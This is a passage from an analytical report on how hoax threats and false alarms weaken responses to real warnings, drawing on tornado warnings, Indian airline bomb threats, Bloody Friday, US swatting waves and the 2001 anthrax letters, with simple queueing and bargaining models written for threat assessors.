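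Elejalde, Naushirvanov and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral response to mobile phone evacuation alerts*, tracked people's behaviour using data from 580,000 phones during the wildfires that killed 137 people around Valparaíso, Chile, in February 2024. Within an hour and a half of the first evacuation message, the number of phones connected to local towers had dropped by 80%. The first message of the following day had no visible effect overall. The researchers suggest alert fatigue, but many of the people most willing to leave had presumably left already or had seen where the fire was going, which could also explain the result. Since the fires were real, the study also provides little evidence about false alarms.

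### Tornado and flood warnings

Weather forecasters have worried for decades that false alarms will lead people to ignore warnings. About 69% of US tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado appears, according to *Reflecting on a Decade of Formalized Tornado Emergencies* (2025). A warning that is right about three times in ten is still a good reason to go to the basement, although the chance that a tornado will hit a particular house is much smaller.

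*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* reports the most worrying result, that US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where more of the warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio (a typical difference between areas) was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, with other factors held constant. Casualty counts don't depend on anyone's memory, but areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways the analysis missed, such as the quality of their housing.

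A telephone survey also found that people were less likely to take shelter in counties with more false alarms. It covered 804 people in counties that had recently had a tornado or a tornado warning. For each additional percentage point of false alarms in a county, the odds that a resident had taken shelter fell by about 5%. At that rate, a ten-point increase would lower the odds by nearly 40%, which is a very large effect. Only 11% of the households sampled took part, and the researchers urged caution.

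In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found no such effect. They surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States and matched their answers with warning records from their counties. Neither the actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had taken protective action. After a false alarm, 58% of respondents said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, while 44%, evidently including some of the same people, said they would be more critical of it.

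One possible reason for the conflict is that false alarms were very common almost everywhere in this survey. The average county false alarm ratio was about 87%, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning over five years had been false. An increase from 85% to 100% may make little difference to people who are already used to false alarms, while an increase from 40% to 70% might have a larger effect.

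Respondents had little idea how common false alarms were in their county. Their guesses averaged 39% and had no correlation with the county's true figure. People in the telephone survey were also poorly informed, and about 65% rated false alarms in their area as very rare. If people take shelter less where false alarms are more common, but can't tell that they are more common, they probably aren't deliberately discounting the warnings. Lim and colleagues found that people who thought false alarms were frequent were slightly more likely to take action. Perhaps people who follow warnings closely notice more false alarms and also act on more warnings.

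A laboratory experiment can control the number of false alarms, which a survey cannot. In the experiment in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants who were in no danger themselves repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads against ice, using a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid that was sometimes wrong. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that 354 people took part and that false alarms had a significant but moderate effect on their decisions. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), which models how communities react to flood warnings, describes the effect as so small that reducing false alarms would not clearly have improved compliance. Both accounts can be right, because a real effect can still be too small for a modest improvement in accuracy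 to matter.

The evidence for floods is thinner. *VigiFlood* (2020) describes a French simulation game about flood alerts and a survey of its players. Before playing, about 18% said they became less vigilant after what they took to be a false alert, and another 15% said they were never vigilant. The percentages seem to come from a sample of only 34 people, many of whom had recently lived through a flood. *VigiFlood* also points out that heavy rain that causes no flood still soaks the ground and raises the rivers, which makes the next rain more dangerous, so it is a mistake to relax after such an alert.

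These studies suggest that false alarms reduce the response somewhat, more in some places than in others, but rarely to nothing. Forecasters also make some warnings stand out by reserving the label "tornado emergency" for the most serious cases, normally once someone has confirmed a tornado. Only 3% of these warnings have been false, but they come too late or not at all for many dangerous storms, including 45% of tornadoes in the second-highest class of damage.

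### Sirens and anonymous threats

All of these warnings come from authorities trying to protect the public, whereas anonymous threats come from people trying to frighten the recipient, and hardly any are real. People who tolerate a forecaster who is wrong seven times in ten may not tolerate strangers who are wrong 999 times in 1,000. The evidence from sirens therefore probably understates how readily people will ignore anonymous threats they receive directly.

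People and agencies usually keep responding after many false alarms, but a flood of hoaxes can weaken the response to authorities' alerts as well as to the hoaxers' threats. A student learns of a bomb threat from a university text message, and an office worker learns of it from the fire bell. Each time an assessor passes a hoax on as an alert, the public gets another false alarm from a source it trusts.

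On 1 November 2026, hackers broke into Ukraine's air-alert app, which more than 6.6 million people rely on. Averre (2026), in *In the Russia-Ukraine war, nothing Is sacred*, reports 122 false alerts in seven minutes, including warnings of radiation and chemical attack. Loudspeakers in the Lviv region broadcast one of the radiation alerts. The operators suspended the app, which also cut off its real warnings, and another alert service spent more than an hour separating real alerts from false ones. A few hours later, users of Russia's emergency app received a warning that nuclear warheads were on their way. Nobody has established who was behind either attack. Averre fears that repeated intrusions could lead civilians to ignore real threats. That is plausible, although a single incident with a known cause may do less damage than months of unexplained false alarms, because people can assume the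 fault has been fixed.

People can distrust an alarm without becoming indifferent to it. In Carnation, a small town below a dam in Washington State, the dam-failure siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake. A resident told Nautilus that if it sounded again she would feel a rush of panic, but would wait and try to find out whether it was real. She is not desensitised in the ordinary sense, because her fear is as strong as ever, but she trusts the siren less. In a real flood, checking could use up the time she needs to escape.

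### India's wave of airline threats

Unlike the public, agencies can write down rules for discounting threats. Indian aviation received 1,019 bomb threats in 2024, many of them in a wave of social media posts that began in mid-October. At first the authorities took expensive precautions. One Air India flight from Delhi to Chicago landed at Iqaluit, in the Canadian Arctic, so that police could search it.

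Officials changed the assessment rules later that month. Previously, a post that named a flight could count as specific and set off a full response. Under the new rules, the committees that assess threats also had to consider the sender, including whether the post came from an anonymous account. Assessors classed 86% of the threats as non-specific or as hoaxes, which would leave about 140 that they treated more seriously.

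This looks much more like discounting than desensitisation, in which, for example, a tired duty officer stops reading the posts and leaves no record of the change. The assessors kept reading the threats and changed their response according to a rule they could defend, check and reverse.

It is harder to say whether the rule is a good one. No bomb turned up in any of the threatened aircraft, but 1,019 empty threats alone rule out only a rate of real bombs above about 1 in 340, at 95% confidence. For an airliner with 180 people aboard, and a value of $10 million per life, a risk of 1 in 340 would mean an average loss of over $5 million per threat, enough to justify a great many searches. The case for doing less has to rest on other evidence, such as the long history of empty airline threats, or a single account that threatens several flights at once. The emphasis on anonymous accounts also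 has a weakness, because a real coercer has good reason to be anonymous.

Other agencies have refused to make this trade-off. Police in Northern Ireland responded to every bomb warning during the conflict there, including hoaxes, and a fair number of the bombs were real.

### Air India Flight 182

On 23 June 1985 a suitcase bomb destroyed Air India Flight 182 off the coast of Ireland as it flew from Canada to India, killing all 329 people on board. The bombers were Sikh extremists based in Canada. The airline had been warning the Canadian authorities of such an attack for months.

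Canadian officials had come to see the airline's frequent warnings as a way to get extra security without paying for it. Although the warnings were not hoaxes and came from a known sender, the officials discounted them much as people discount repeated hoaxes. If an airline will ask for protection whether or not it has learned anything new, another request is weak evidence of danger.

The reasoning is sound, but it applies only to the fact that a warning arrived, not to what the warning contained. On 1 June the airline sent a telex warning of possible sabotage with time-delay devices hidden in the aircraft or in checked baggage. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police asked Canada's new intelligence service for a threat assessment but did not pass on the telex, and the service replied that it knew of no specific threat.

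A public inquiry under John Major, a retired judge of Canada's Supreme Court, found in 2010 that the government had held enough information before the bombing for a competent analyst who saw all of it to conclude that the flight was at high risk. Agencies had kept what they knew from one another, and security measures were designed more to stop hijackers than to find bombs in luggage. Weariness with the airline was only part of the failure, but the belief that it was crying wolf gave officials less reason to combine what they knew.

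### Who gains from a weaker response

The bombers of Flight 182 made no demands and gave no warning, so officials' disbelief could only help them. Likewise, a missile attack on Kyiv kills more residents when they stop going to shelters.

The same indifference hurts a coercer, which needs to be believed. Much of the pressure on a government to give in may come from a frightened public, and people who have grown used to bomb threats put little pressure on anyone. Rules like India's can weaken the coercer further, because they let officials set a demand aside before anyone with the power to grant it has read it. An agency's written rule may also outlast the public's fatigue, which a single explosion can reverse.

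In Kyiv, Odesa and Israel, people who had grown used to the sirens took them seriously again after a hit nearby. A coercer that can do real harm but is being ignored among the hoaxers could expect a small attack to have the same effect, which gives it a reason to attack. Doing so would give investigators leads and might make the target less willing to make a deal. But only senders who can carry out their threats have this option, and they are the ones an assessor should least want to provoke. Precautions that don't depend on the public's alertness, such as matching every suitcase to a passenger on board, protect against both this coercer and a bomber who gives no warning.

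## How hoaxes use up the capacity to investigate

Even an assessor who takes every threat seriously can investigate only so many in a day. When more arrive, some have to wait, and the real threat usually waits with the rest. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a way to calculate the wait.

### Why delays grow so quickly

In the simplest queue, one team works through cases one at a time in the order they arrive. The arrival rate is the average number of new cases a day. The service rate is the average number the team could clear in a day if it never ran out of work. Cases arrive at random, and some take much longer than others. The average time between a case's arrival and the team's verdict is then

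average time in days = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

For a team that can clear 20 cases a day, this gives:

| New cases a day | Share of the team's time in use | Average time to a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.1 day |
| 15 | 75% | 0.2 day |
| 18 | 90% | 0.5 day |
| 19 | 95% | 1 day |
| 19.5 | 97.5% | 2 days |

When more than 20 cases arrive a day, the team falls further behind. At 25 a day, the backlog grows by five cases daily, so after a month a new case waits behind about 150 others, more than a week's work.

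Delays rise so steeply because cases come in bunches, and the team can clear a bunch only with its spare capacity. With 10 arrivals a day, the team can handle 10 more, so it clears five extra cases in about half a day. With 19 arrivals, it can handle only one more, so the same five cases take about five days, and more bunches usually arrive in the meantime. If every case took the same time, waits would be about half as long, but they would still rise steeply as arrivals neared capacity.

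When a team is near capacity, hoaxes therefore delay the verdict on a real threat faster than they lower belief in it. Suppose one of the ten daily threats is real, and nine more hoaxes arrive each day. The chance that any given threat is real falls by about half, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 19, while the average wait for a verdict becomes ten times as long. If the team had plenty of spare capacity, the same nine hoaxes would barely lengthen the wait.

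### Sorting by urgency

Emergency services rarely work in order of arrival. Suppose the team screens each new threat with the test from the earlier example, which flags 90% of hoaxes and 10% of real threats, and deals with the unflagged ones first. If nearly all of the 19 daily threats are hoaxes, about two a day will count as urgent. The team finishes those an average of 0.1 day after they arrive, as if it had only 10 cases a day, and the others after 1.1 days. The team does no less work than before, but most of the waiting now falls on threats that look like hoaxes.

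Sorting protects the urgent cases even when the team is overloaded. At 25 threats a day, threats that pass the test still take about 0.1 day, while the backlog of routine cases grows without limit.

The one real threat in ten that fails the test ends up in that pile. At 19 arrivals a day, it takes about eleven times as long as a real threat that passes. At 25 a day, its delay depends on how long the overload has lasted, and the team may not reach it before the deadline. This mistake is most likely when a coercer is vague about where its bomb is, because vague threats look like hoaxes.

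A cautious team can avoid that mistake by marking more threats as urgent, but then urgent threats take longer to handle. If it marks 17 of the 19 as urgent, each takes nearly nine hours on average instead of two and a half. Many hoaxers push teams toward this by inventing the kinds of emergency that dispatchers have to put first.

### Hoaxes in Belfast

Some of the best-known figures on large numbers of hoaxes come from the conflict in Northern Ireland. Brown cites a 1971 report in which the chief constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary (RUC), then Northern Ireland's police force, put bomb hoaxes in Belfast at "some twenty each day". Each one meant evacuating buildings and diverting traffic. However, the RUC counted only 658 hoax incidents in 1971–2, which Belfast alone would have reached in 33 days at that rate. The chief constable may have been describing an unusually bad period, or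 officers may have recorded only some of the hoaxes.

A bomb disposal officer recalled that from 1973 the police in London sometimes received as many as 200 hoax calls in a day. The British Army's bomb disposal unit investigated 572 hoaxes between July 1976 and July 1977, or about one and a half a day. That total isn't evidence that hoaxes had become rarer, because it leaves out every hoax that the police dealt with alone.

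These are all arrival rates, and without service rates nobody can tell how close the police and army came to their limit. Each check was probably slow, though, because the IRA also used false warnings to lure police into ambushes. An RUC intelligence specialist told Brown that officers had to treat every warning as a possible trap.

### Bloody Friday

On the afternoon of 21 July 1972, the IRA set off about twenty bombs in Belfast in little more than an hour. The bombs killed nine people and injured about 130. Melaugh writes in *'Bloody Friday'*, a summary for Ulster University's archive on the conflict, that there were also numerous hoax warnings that day. Many people believe the hoaxers meant to hamper the security forces.

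The two sides immediately disagreed about who was to blame. The IRA said it had told several organisations where the bombs were at least 30 minutes to an hour before each explosion, according to CAIN's *Irish Republican Army (IRA) Statement, 21 July 1972*. William Whitelaw, the British minister responsible for Northern Ireland, told Parliament that "No adequate warnings were given", according to the Northern Ireland Office's *Bloody Friday* (1972). The RUC pointed to the confusion the hoaxes had caused, according to The Irish Times' *Horror of North's worst day of bomb devastation will never be forgotten*.

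One police officer's account makes the hoaxes look less important. The Irish Examiner's *Bomb blitz kills nine people, terrorises city* quotes the officer as saying that at one stage the force was handling 21 bomb scares, 20 of them real. If so, only one scare at that point was a hoax, and the police would have been overwhelmed without it. Timing also matters, because 20 hoaxes spread evenly over a day come 72 minutes apart, which is a very different problem from 21 scares at once.

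The charity Paper Trail obtained army logs through freedom of information requests and describes them in *Bloody Friday* (2022). By 2:30 p.m., an army headquarters had logged a warning of a 200-pound bomb at the Oxford Street bus station, but a soldier later said that his patrol received its orders only at 2:40. The bomb killed six people when it went off at about 3:02, while the patrol was trying to find it and clear the area. Part of the ten-minute delay before the patrol got its orders might have occurred on a quiet day too, because warnings had to pass through a chain of offices before reaching anyone on the street.

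The delay at Cavehill Road was much worse. At 2:06 the army logged the location and the make, colour and registration number of the car holding the bomb. The bomb exploded more than an hour later and killed three people, including Stephen Parker, a 14-year-old who was trying to clear the shops himself. Neither the police nor the army recorded any attempt to clear the area, and officials later said the attack had come without warning.

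Overload doesn't fully explain this failure. The Northern Ireland Office put the first explosion at 2:10, so the warning arrived before the worst of the afternoon, although soldiers were already dealing with another large bomb near the bus station. Someone may have failed to pass the message on. Bloody Friday is strong evidence that many threats at once can overwhelm responders, but fairly weak evidence that hoaxes did so.

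### Emergency calls in 2025 and 2026

The best recent survey of emergency call centres appears in the *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026) from the Public Safety Threat Alliance, which shares information about threats among emergency services. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the alliance and a professional association for emergency communications staff asked call centres about swatting, and 766 replied. Of these, 641 had handled at least one incident in the past year, 65 had handled none, and 60 could not track the number.

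Of the 641 centres, 473 had handled between one and five swatting incidents in the year, and only 68 had handled more than ten. Centres with a swatting problem may also have been keener to reply. A few calls a year add almost nothing to the average load of a centre that answers the phone all day, although the report calls swatting a recurring drain on daily operations.

The burden comes from the size of each response. When a caller reported a gunman at Villanova University in Pennsylvania on 21 August 2025, hundreds of officers went to the campus, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *2 Hoax Active Shooter Incidents Shake Villanova University* (2025). Police put a call like this ahead of others and send most of the officers in the area, so people with other emergencies have to wait. The alliance adds that calls from frightened parents can overwhelm the phone lines during a school hoax.

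The Villanova hoax was part of a wave of false reports. A group called Purgatory very likely made false reports about at least ten US universities in five days, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Information Sharing Following College Active Shooter Reports*. At the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga, about an hour passed between the call and the announcement that police had found no sign of a threat. By early in that academic year, as many as 20 colleges had received such hoaxes, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Surge in Swatting Incidents*. The alliance reports that several university campuses evacuated in early 2026 after coordinated hoaxes.

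Estimates of the cost vary widely. One city put a single response at up to $25,000 and another at $100,000, according to an opinion article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). David Riedman, who runs a database of US school shootings, estimates that police responses to school hoaxes cost at least $82.3 million in 2023. He calls this figure rough, and much of it is presumably wages that police departments would have paid anyway. What those officers would otherwise have been doing matters more to whether hoaxes exhaust police capacity, but the alliance's survey did not measure how long other callers waited.

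Hoaxes also take up time after the emergency is over. According to the alliance, when a centre is short of staff and calls are waiting, call-takers move on to the next call and neglect the detailed records. Those records would help other centres recognise the same hoaxer, so a backlog can make later calls harder to sort accurately.

### What a coercer gains when investigators are busy

An exhausted police force helps an attacker who makes no demands. A coercer benefits only if the target gives in, and it's much less clear that exhausting the police makes that more likely.

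When hoaxes overstretch the police, a real attack can do more damage, because searches start later and find less, and ambulances may be elsewhere. A target that can't count on protection has more reason to pay, but only if it knows the police are overstretched and believes the threat. Learning that hoaxes are the cause gives it less reason to believe the threat, since most threats are then hoaxes.

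In the earlier payment example, the target should pay each sender's price of 100 if there are fewer than 30 threats and searches work well, or fewer than 50 if exhaustion makes searches useless. Suppose hoaxes raise the number of threats from 25 to 60 and completely exhaust the searchers. The target would have paid at 25 threats, when each payment was worth 120. At 60, each payment is worth only 83, so the target refuses, even though exhaustion has made the coercer more dangerous.

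The result changes if the hoaxes go to other people. A company that receives one threat while the police are busy elsewhere loses protection, but it has received no similar threats itself. It might then pay, unless the police tell it how many empty threats they have seen that week.

Delay can also hurt a coercer by holding up the check that would prove its threat real. The 1979 demand to the General Electric nuclear plant became credible once the plant found its uranium missing. Suppose a similar check had to go through the queue described above, and payment were due within a day. At 10 cases a day, the result would almost always arrive in time. At 19 a day, it would be late 37% of the time, and the target would have to decide on little more than the base rate of real threats. It would probably refuse, and the coercer might then carry out the threat. A longer deadline would let the check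 finish, but it would also give investigators more time to find the coercer.

When hoaxes exhaust responders, the sender of a real warning can suffer too. If the IRA's account of its warnings is true, it wanted people to leave before the bombs went off on Bloody Friday. The deaths caused an enormous public reaction, and Melaugh reports that they led the British government to launch its biggest military operation since the 1956 Suez crisis, to retake the areas of Belfast and Derry that were "no-go" for its forces.

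### How investigators adapt

All these calculations assume a fixed service rate, but investigators can change it. When 19 cases arrive a day, a team that learns to clear 21 instead of 20 halves its average delay. If a quick check could settle half the cases in almost no time, the delay would fall by about 90%.

Police in Northern Ireland saved effort by matching their response to how credible a warning seemed. Former officers told Brown that they gave a "cursory check" to calls that sounded childish and their full attention to credible ones. India's revised procedure for airline threats followed similar reasoning. Cleveland Police (2026), a force in north-east England, recorded 1,405 hoax calls in 2025, and its armed officers attended only eight of them. Many of the other calls may have involved no threat of violence, so these figures don't measure how well the force sorts threats, but they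 show that most hoaxes need not tie up armed officers, who are the scarcest.

Riedman argues in *What is swatting and is it getting worse?* that US police should do much more of this. Real school shootings produce many calls. When a student opened fire at Oxford High School in Michigan in 2021, the emergency centre received more than 100 calls in the first minute. A single call about a shooting is therefore probably a hoax. Riedman puts the probability at 99.999999%, but nobody could have measured it that precisely. Multiple calls don't prove that a shooting is real either, since several came in about Villanova, where there was no gunman. Still, the number of callers is good evidence and takes no extra effort to collect.

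An expert in The Philadelphia Inquirer's article says police must treat each call as real until they know otherwise. Riedman's proposal is closer to this than it sounds, because he would still send the first officers at once while a supervisor calls the school. If all is well there, the rest of the response stops. Fire departments scale back this way every day.

Fast checks can also prevent harm on campus. At the University of Kentucky, police arrived within two minutes of a false report and used the campus cameras to confirm there was no threat, according to WTOP's *College campuses nationwide rocked by dangerous ‘swatting’ incidents* (2025). The university never had to send an alert. The University of South Carolina (2025) did send alerts after two hoax calls the same month. Two students suffered minor injuries as they left the library, which stayed closed until the next morning.

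Shared intelligence can sometimes expose a hoax before officers set out. The Center for Internet Security reports that its analysts observed some of the August 2025 calls live and told the police, and that similar information helped an entertainment company avoid an evacuation. The center sells memberships to this service, so it has a reason to advertise successes. Sharing is patchy elsewhere. The FBI runs an online space where agencies can pool swatting reports, according to the Joint Counterterrorism Assessment Team, but only 152 of the 766 respondents to the alliance's survey said they notify the FBI. In that survey, 277 said no outside body tracks their incidents, and 445 wanted a national database.

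These methods work best on claims about something happening now. A camera can show that there is no gunman in a library, but it can't show that nobody has hidden a bomb or stolen a company's files. In March 2026, according to the alliance, someone used an AI-generated voice to demand $10,000 from a police dispatcher and threatened to set off a bomb if nobody paid. Witnesses could not confirm or contradict that call. Such a demand usually takes longer to check, but investigators can start sooner if quicker methods have already ruled out the false reports of gunmen.

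## How hoaxes hide the sender of a real threat

Hoaxes can make a coercer harder to find, because police then have many senders to look for and perhaps only one of them is dangerous. They can also let a coercer who becomes a suspect plausibly claim that somebody else sent the message.

### Why cover reduces belief

Suppose N people each send one threat, the messages look alike, and exactly one is real. An investigator who traces one sender at random has a 1/N chance of finding the person who sent the real threat. A target that reads one of the messages should also give it a 1/N chance of being real. The two probabilities match because neither the investigator nor the target can tell which message is real.

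This limits how many hoaxers a coercer can hide among and still be paid. In the earlier payment example, the target paid only if it thought a threat had at least a 2% chance of being real, so the coercer could be one of at most 50 senders. If police can trace five senders before the deadline, they have at least a 10% chance of catching that coercer. Among 1,000 senders, the risk falls to 0.5%, but the target no longer pays. More generally, if the target pays only when the chance that a threat is real is at least p, and police can trace k senders, a coercer who could still be paid has at least a k × p chance of being caught.

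One person who sends many hoaxes can make a real threat as hard to believe as many separate hoaxers would, while hiding its sender far less. Suppose one hoaxer sends 99 threats and the coercer sends one. A target that doesn't know this gives each message a 1% chance of being real. But police who notice that 99 of the messages share a style or an origin have only two senders to find, rather than 100.

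### When a target believes a sender nobody can find

Investigators can know which message is real and still not know who sent it if they can't trace it. For example, an extortionist might show a company some of its own stolen files, which could prove the theft without revealing anything about the thief.

A sender whom nobody can trace is about as safe alone as among 1,000 hoaxers, and is more likely to be paid when alone. Hoaxes give much protection only to a coercer that police could trace, and they also make its threat less likely to be believed.

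Evidence that convinces a target often also helps identify the sender, as the missing uranium did at the General Electric plant. This works against the coercer only if investigators see the evidence. A company embarrassed by a theft might keep the proof to itself. The police would then have 1,000 similar messages, while the company would be nearly certain that one of them was real. The coercer could pressure the company while staying hidden among the hoaxes. Sharing the proof with police would make the coercer easier to find, even if the company had already decided to pay.

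A coercer can also have both deniability and leverage, because a court needs far more certainty to convict than a frightened target needs to pay. If ten people could have sent a threat, the target sees a 10% chance that it is real, five times the level needed to make it pay, but no court would convict someone on those odds. A few hoaxers could therefore help a coercer more than thousands would. This advantage is fragile because police may be able to trace all ten senders and find other evidence against the right one.

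### Before and after the demand

A coercer benefits most from cover while it is preparing, because it hasn't demanded anything yet and loses nothing if nobody believes it is a threat. Hoaxes help if they cause investigators to overlook a tip about the coercer or keep them too busy to follow one up, but they can't hide a theft that shows up in a stock check.

Resembling the hoaxes protects the coercer until it makes its demand. The resemblance then becomes a disadvantage, because the target has to tell the real demand apart from the hoaxes.

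Afterwards the coercer again wants to avoid being identified, but hoaxes provide less cover than before. If the target pays, investigators can focus on whoever collected the money. If the target refuses and the coercer carries out the threat, the harm usually shows which message was real, so police can rule out most of the hoaxers. The search is also likely to be much larger than any that followed the threat alone.

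### The NBC letters of 2001

Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, two threatening letters reached the New York office of Tom Brokaw, who presented NBC's evening news. One contained anthrax, a bacterium that can kill, and the other was a hoax. Investigators knew only about the hoax for more than two weeks.

The real letter bore a postmark of 18 September from Trenton, New Jersey, and arrived between 19 and 25 September. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) reproduces its text. The letter had the date of the 11 September attacks at the top, then "This is next", advice to take penicillin, and slogans against America and Israel. It did not mention anthrax or demand anything. A brown substance like sand fell out when a clerical employee opened the letter. The substance raised no suspicion, according to Time's *Deadly Delivery*, and she threw it away. The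 letter went into a file with other threatening mail.

The hoax letter was postmarked 20 September in St. Petersburg, Florida, and contained white powder. NBC opened it on 25 September and called the FBI, and two agents collected it the next day. At a press conference recorded in CNN's *Anthrax Scare* (2001), Barry Mawn, who ran the FBI's New York office, said the agents had been waiting to talk to the victim, Brokaw's assistant, before sending the letter to a laboratory. The FBI's evidence specialists were all at the ruins of the World Trade Center, so agents without that training had collected the letter.

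The assistant had handled both letters and developed a sore on her chest. On 1 October a doctor put her on antibiotics and told the city's Health Department that he suspected anthrax. The department got the St. Petersburg letter from the FBI, tested the powder and found no anthrax. According to newspaper reports reproduced in *Erin O'Connor, Assistant to NBC News Anchor Tom Brokow* (2015), city health officials then decided not to tell the mayor's office, and the FBI, busy with dozens of other scares, did nothing more with the letter.

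On 12 October a skin sample from the assistant tested positive for anthrax. Officials still suspected the hoax letter. "The most likely explanation is it was linked to this particular letter," said Steven Ostroff of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in the Southeast Missourian's *NBC employee gets anthrax* (2001). NBC's own broadcast that evening emphasised the hoax letter's St. Petersburg postmark, according to On the Media's *Network Anthrax* (2001), although the letter that held the anthrax, from Trenton, was in the network's building. The police and FBI searched NBC's offices that day and learned of the Trenton letter for the first time. It had been at NBC for 17 to 23 days before investigators collected it, and it tested positive on 13 October. Tests also found anthrax spores on a police officer and two laboratory technicians who had handled it, PBS NewsHour's *Five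 Exposed to Anthrax in New York From NBC Letter* (2001) reported.

The better-known delay, in testing the hoax letter, was much shorter. The New York Times first reported it as nearly two weeks, then corrected this to five or six days. Faster testing would only have shown sooner that the powder was harmless.

### How much the hoax letter delayed investigators

The hoax probably had little to do with the first mistake. NBC's chairman, Robert Wright, told the press conference that the network had received many threatening letters in those weeks and that staff passed only certain types to security. The Trenton letter was therefore already mixed in with similar-looking mail, and it might have stayed in the file even without the St. Petersburg letter. A companion letter to the New York Post, with the same postmark, came to light only on 19 October, a week after the news about NBC broke.

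The hoax mattered more from 1 October, when a doctor suspected anthrax and the hoax letter was the obvious one to test. When it tested negative, officials had good reason to ask what else the assistant had handled, but they seem to have become less worried about anthrax instead. They could have suspected another source from the date of her illness. CDC's *Investigation of Anthrax Associated with Intentional Exposure and Interim Public Health Guidelines* (2001) dated the sore to 25 September, the day NBC opened the hoax letter, and gave the incubation period for skin anthrax as one to twelve days. If that date is right, the sore appeared too soon for the hoax letter to be a good explanation. But on 12 October a federal health official had dated the sore to 28 September, which made the hoax letter look quite plausible as the source.

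The hoax may even have helped, because the doctor knew his patient had handled a suspicious letter. Without that information, a Manhattan doctor might have been slower to think of anthrax.

The two letters looked different, so the case departs from the simple 1/N model. White powder looked more like a germ attack than brown grains did, and investigators who judged by appearance would have tested the hoax first every time. The real letter was therefore better hidden than if they had chosen at random. As in the model, better cover came with lower credibility, since the people who handled the real letter did not treat it as dangerous.

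However, the case is weak evidence on whether cover helps a coercer, because the sender was not bargaining for a concession and so had none to lose when NBC filed the letter away. The Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, had mailed the anthrax letters alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested that conclusion. The department theorized that he acted because his life's work appeared likely to fail "absent an unexpected event". If so, he needed people to be alarmed about anthrax but did not need anyone to negotiate with him.

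The sender could achieve even that aim only if somebody noticed the letters. Two more, postmarked 9 October and addressed to US senators, contained the sentence "We have this anthrax." The sender may have become more explicit because the first letters had produced so little reaction, though the wording alone can't establish that.

Finding the right letter did not quickly lead investigators to its sender. The Trenton postmark covered more than 100 collection boxes and post offices (McShane, 2001, *New anthrax exposures reported*). Investigators looked at over 1,000 possible suspects, chosen partly for their scientific skill and access to the right strain. Their best lead was the spores themselves, which genetic tests traced in 2007 to a single batch that Ivins had created and maintained. The sender stayed hidden for those six years mostly because many people might have had access to the strain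 and genetic testing was still limited. Hoaxers added to the work (Mawn called their letters "a tremendous drain on resources"), but a hoaxer with harmless powder was not a strong suspect in an anthrax murder.

### Unclaimed attacks and false claims

Like most terrorists of the period, the anthrax sender never publicly took responsibility. Only 12.4% of the terrorist attacks recorded from 1998 to 2011 were claimed, according to American University's *Terrorists Strategically Avoid Credit for Attacks*. In the 1970s the figure was 61%. The exact percentages are uncertain because a database can miss claims that the press did not report. Kearns, Conlon and Young (2014) say more cautiously in *Lying About Terrorism* that over half of attacks are not credibly claimed.

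Many attackers evidently think they don't need credit. *The Strategic Logic of Credit Claiming* (2016) argues that leaders of terrorist groups claim an attack only if they expect to gain politically. If they expect a backlash instead, they can do the damage and stay silent, which gives them cover even when nobody else sends hoaxes.

A coercer can't use silence in this way. Min (2013), in *Taking Responsibility*, suggests that much of an attack's communicative and strategic effect may depend on whether anyone publicly claims responsibility. For a coercer the claim is nearly indispensable, because the target must know what to concede and believe that the sender can stop the harm. The coercer doesn't have to give a real name. The Bishop signed his letters with an invented one, which let his targets connect one threat with the next and let investigators treat the letters as a single case.

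False claims of responsibility make it harder to identify who is behind a real attack. According to American University's account, a group might take credit for an attack it did not commit because it wants its enemies to consider it a credible threat, because it lacks the power it is trying to display, or because it wants to keep another group from demonstrating its own power.

Suppose a coercer whom everyone has ignored carries out a small attack to make itself believed, and five other groups claim it. The target now knows that somebody can do harm, but without further evidence, each of the six claimants has only about a 17% chance of being responsible. In the earlier payment example, paying any one of them would still be worth about 830, against a price of 100, so the target might pay several. With 100 claimants, a payment would be worth only 50, and the target should refuse. An attack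 can therefore restore a coercer's leverage only when there are few false claimants. An assessor can reduce the effect of false claims by giving more weight to a demand that arrived before the attack than to a claim from somebody who could have read about it in the news.

Kearns and colleagues also describe lies that shift blame to someone else. In a "false flag" attack, a group carries out the violence and blames a rival. In the "hot-potato problem", a group that did not commit an attack blames a rival for it. Either lie can protect an attacker who wants only to do damage, since police may pursue the wrong people. A coercer that blamed a rival for its own attack would lose its leverage, because the target might then bargain with the rival, which has no power to stop the next attack.

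## How armed groups with real bombs behaved among hoaxers

The IRA and ETA, an armed Basque separatist group, often phoned in warnings of real bombs while pranksters were phoning in hoaxes. Both groups wanted the police to believe them. On 15 June 1996 the IRA parked a lorry bomb in the centre of Manchester, which was full of Saturday shoppers, and gave about ninety minutes' notice. Police found the lorry and cleared the streets. By Brown's account, the explosion did roughly £1 billion of damage but killed nobody. If the police had dismissed the calls as pranks, the IRA would probably have killed many people it had political reasons to spare.

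Brown interviewed former members of both groups, along with police officers and journalists who had handled their calls. He argues that frequent pranks can make militants more truthful, even though pranks also make true warnings harder to believe.

### Why pranks might keep militants truthful

The model that earlier showed when a government should respond to a warning also applies to militants who have no bomb in place and are deciding whether to phone in a false warning. If the police clear the area, the government loses G, and the militants value the disruption at G. But a false warning that works also harms the militants politically, by an amount Y, because it disrupts the lives of their own supporters and makes their later statements harder to believe. A successful lie is therefore worth G − Y to them.

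If the militants stay quiet, a prankster may call instead, with probability ω. The police then clear the area and the militants gain G without paying Y. Silence is worth ωG on average, so the militants stay quiet when ωG is greater than G − Y, which rearranges to

Y > (1 − ω)G

As pranks become more common, the right-hand side shrinks, so a smaller political penalty is enough to keep the militants truthful. They have less reason to lie when pranksters are already causing the disruption.

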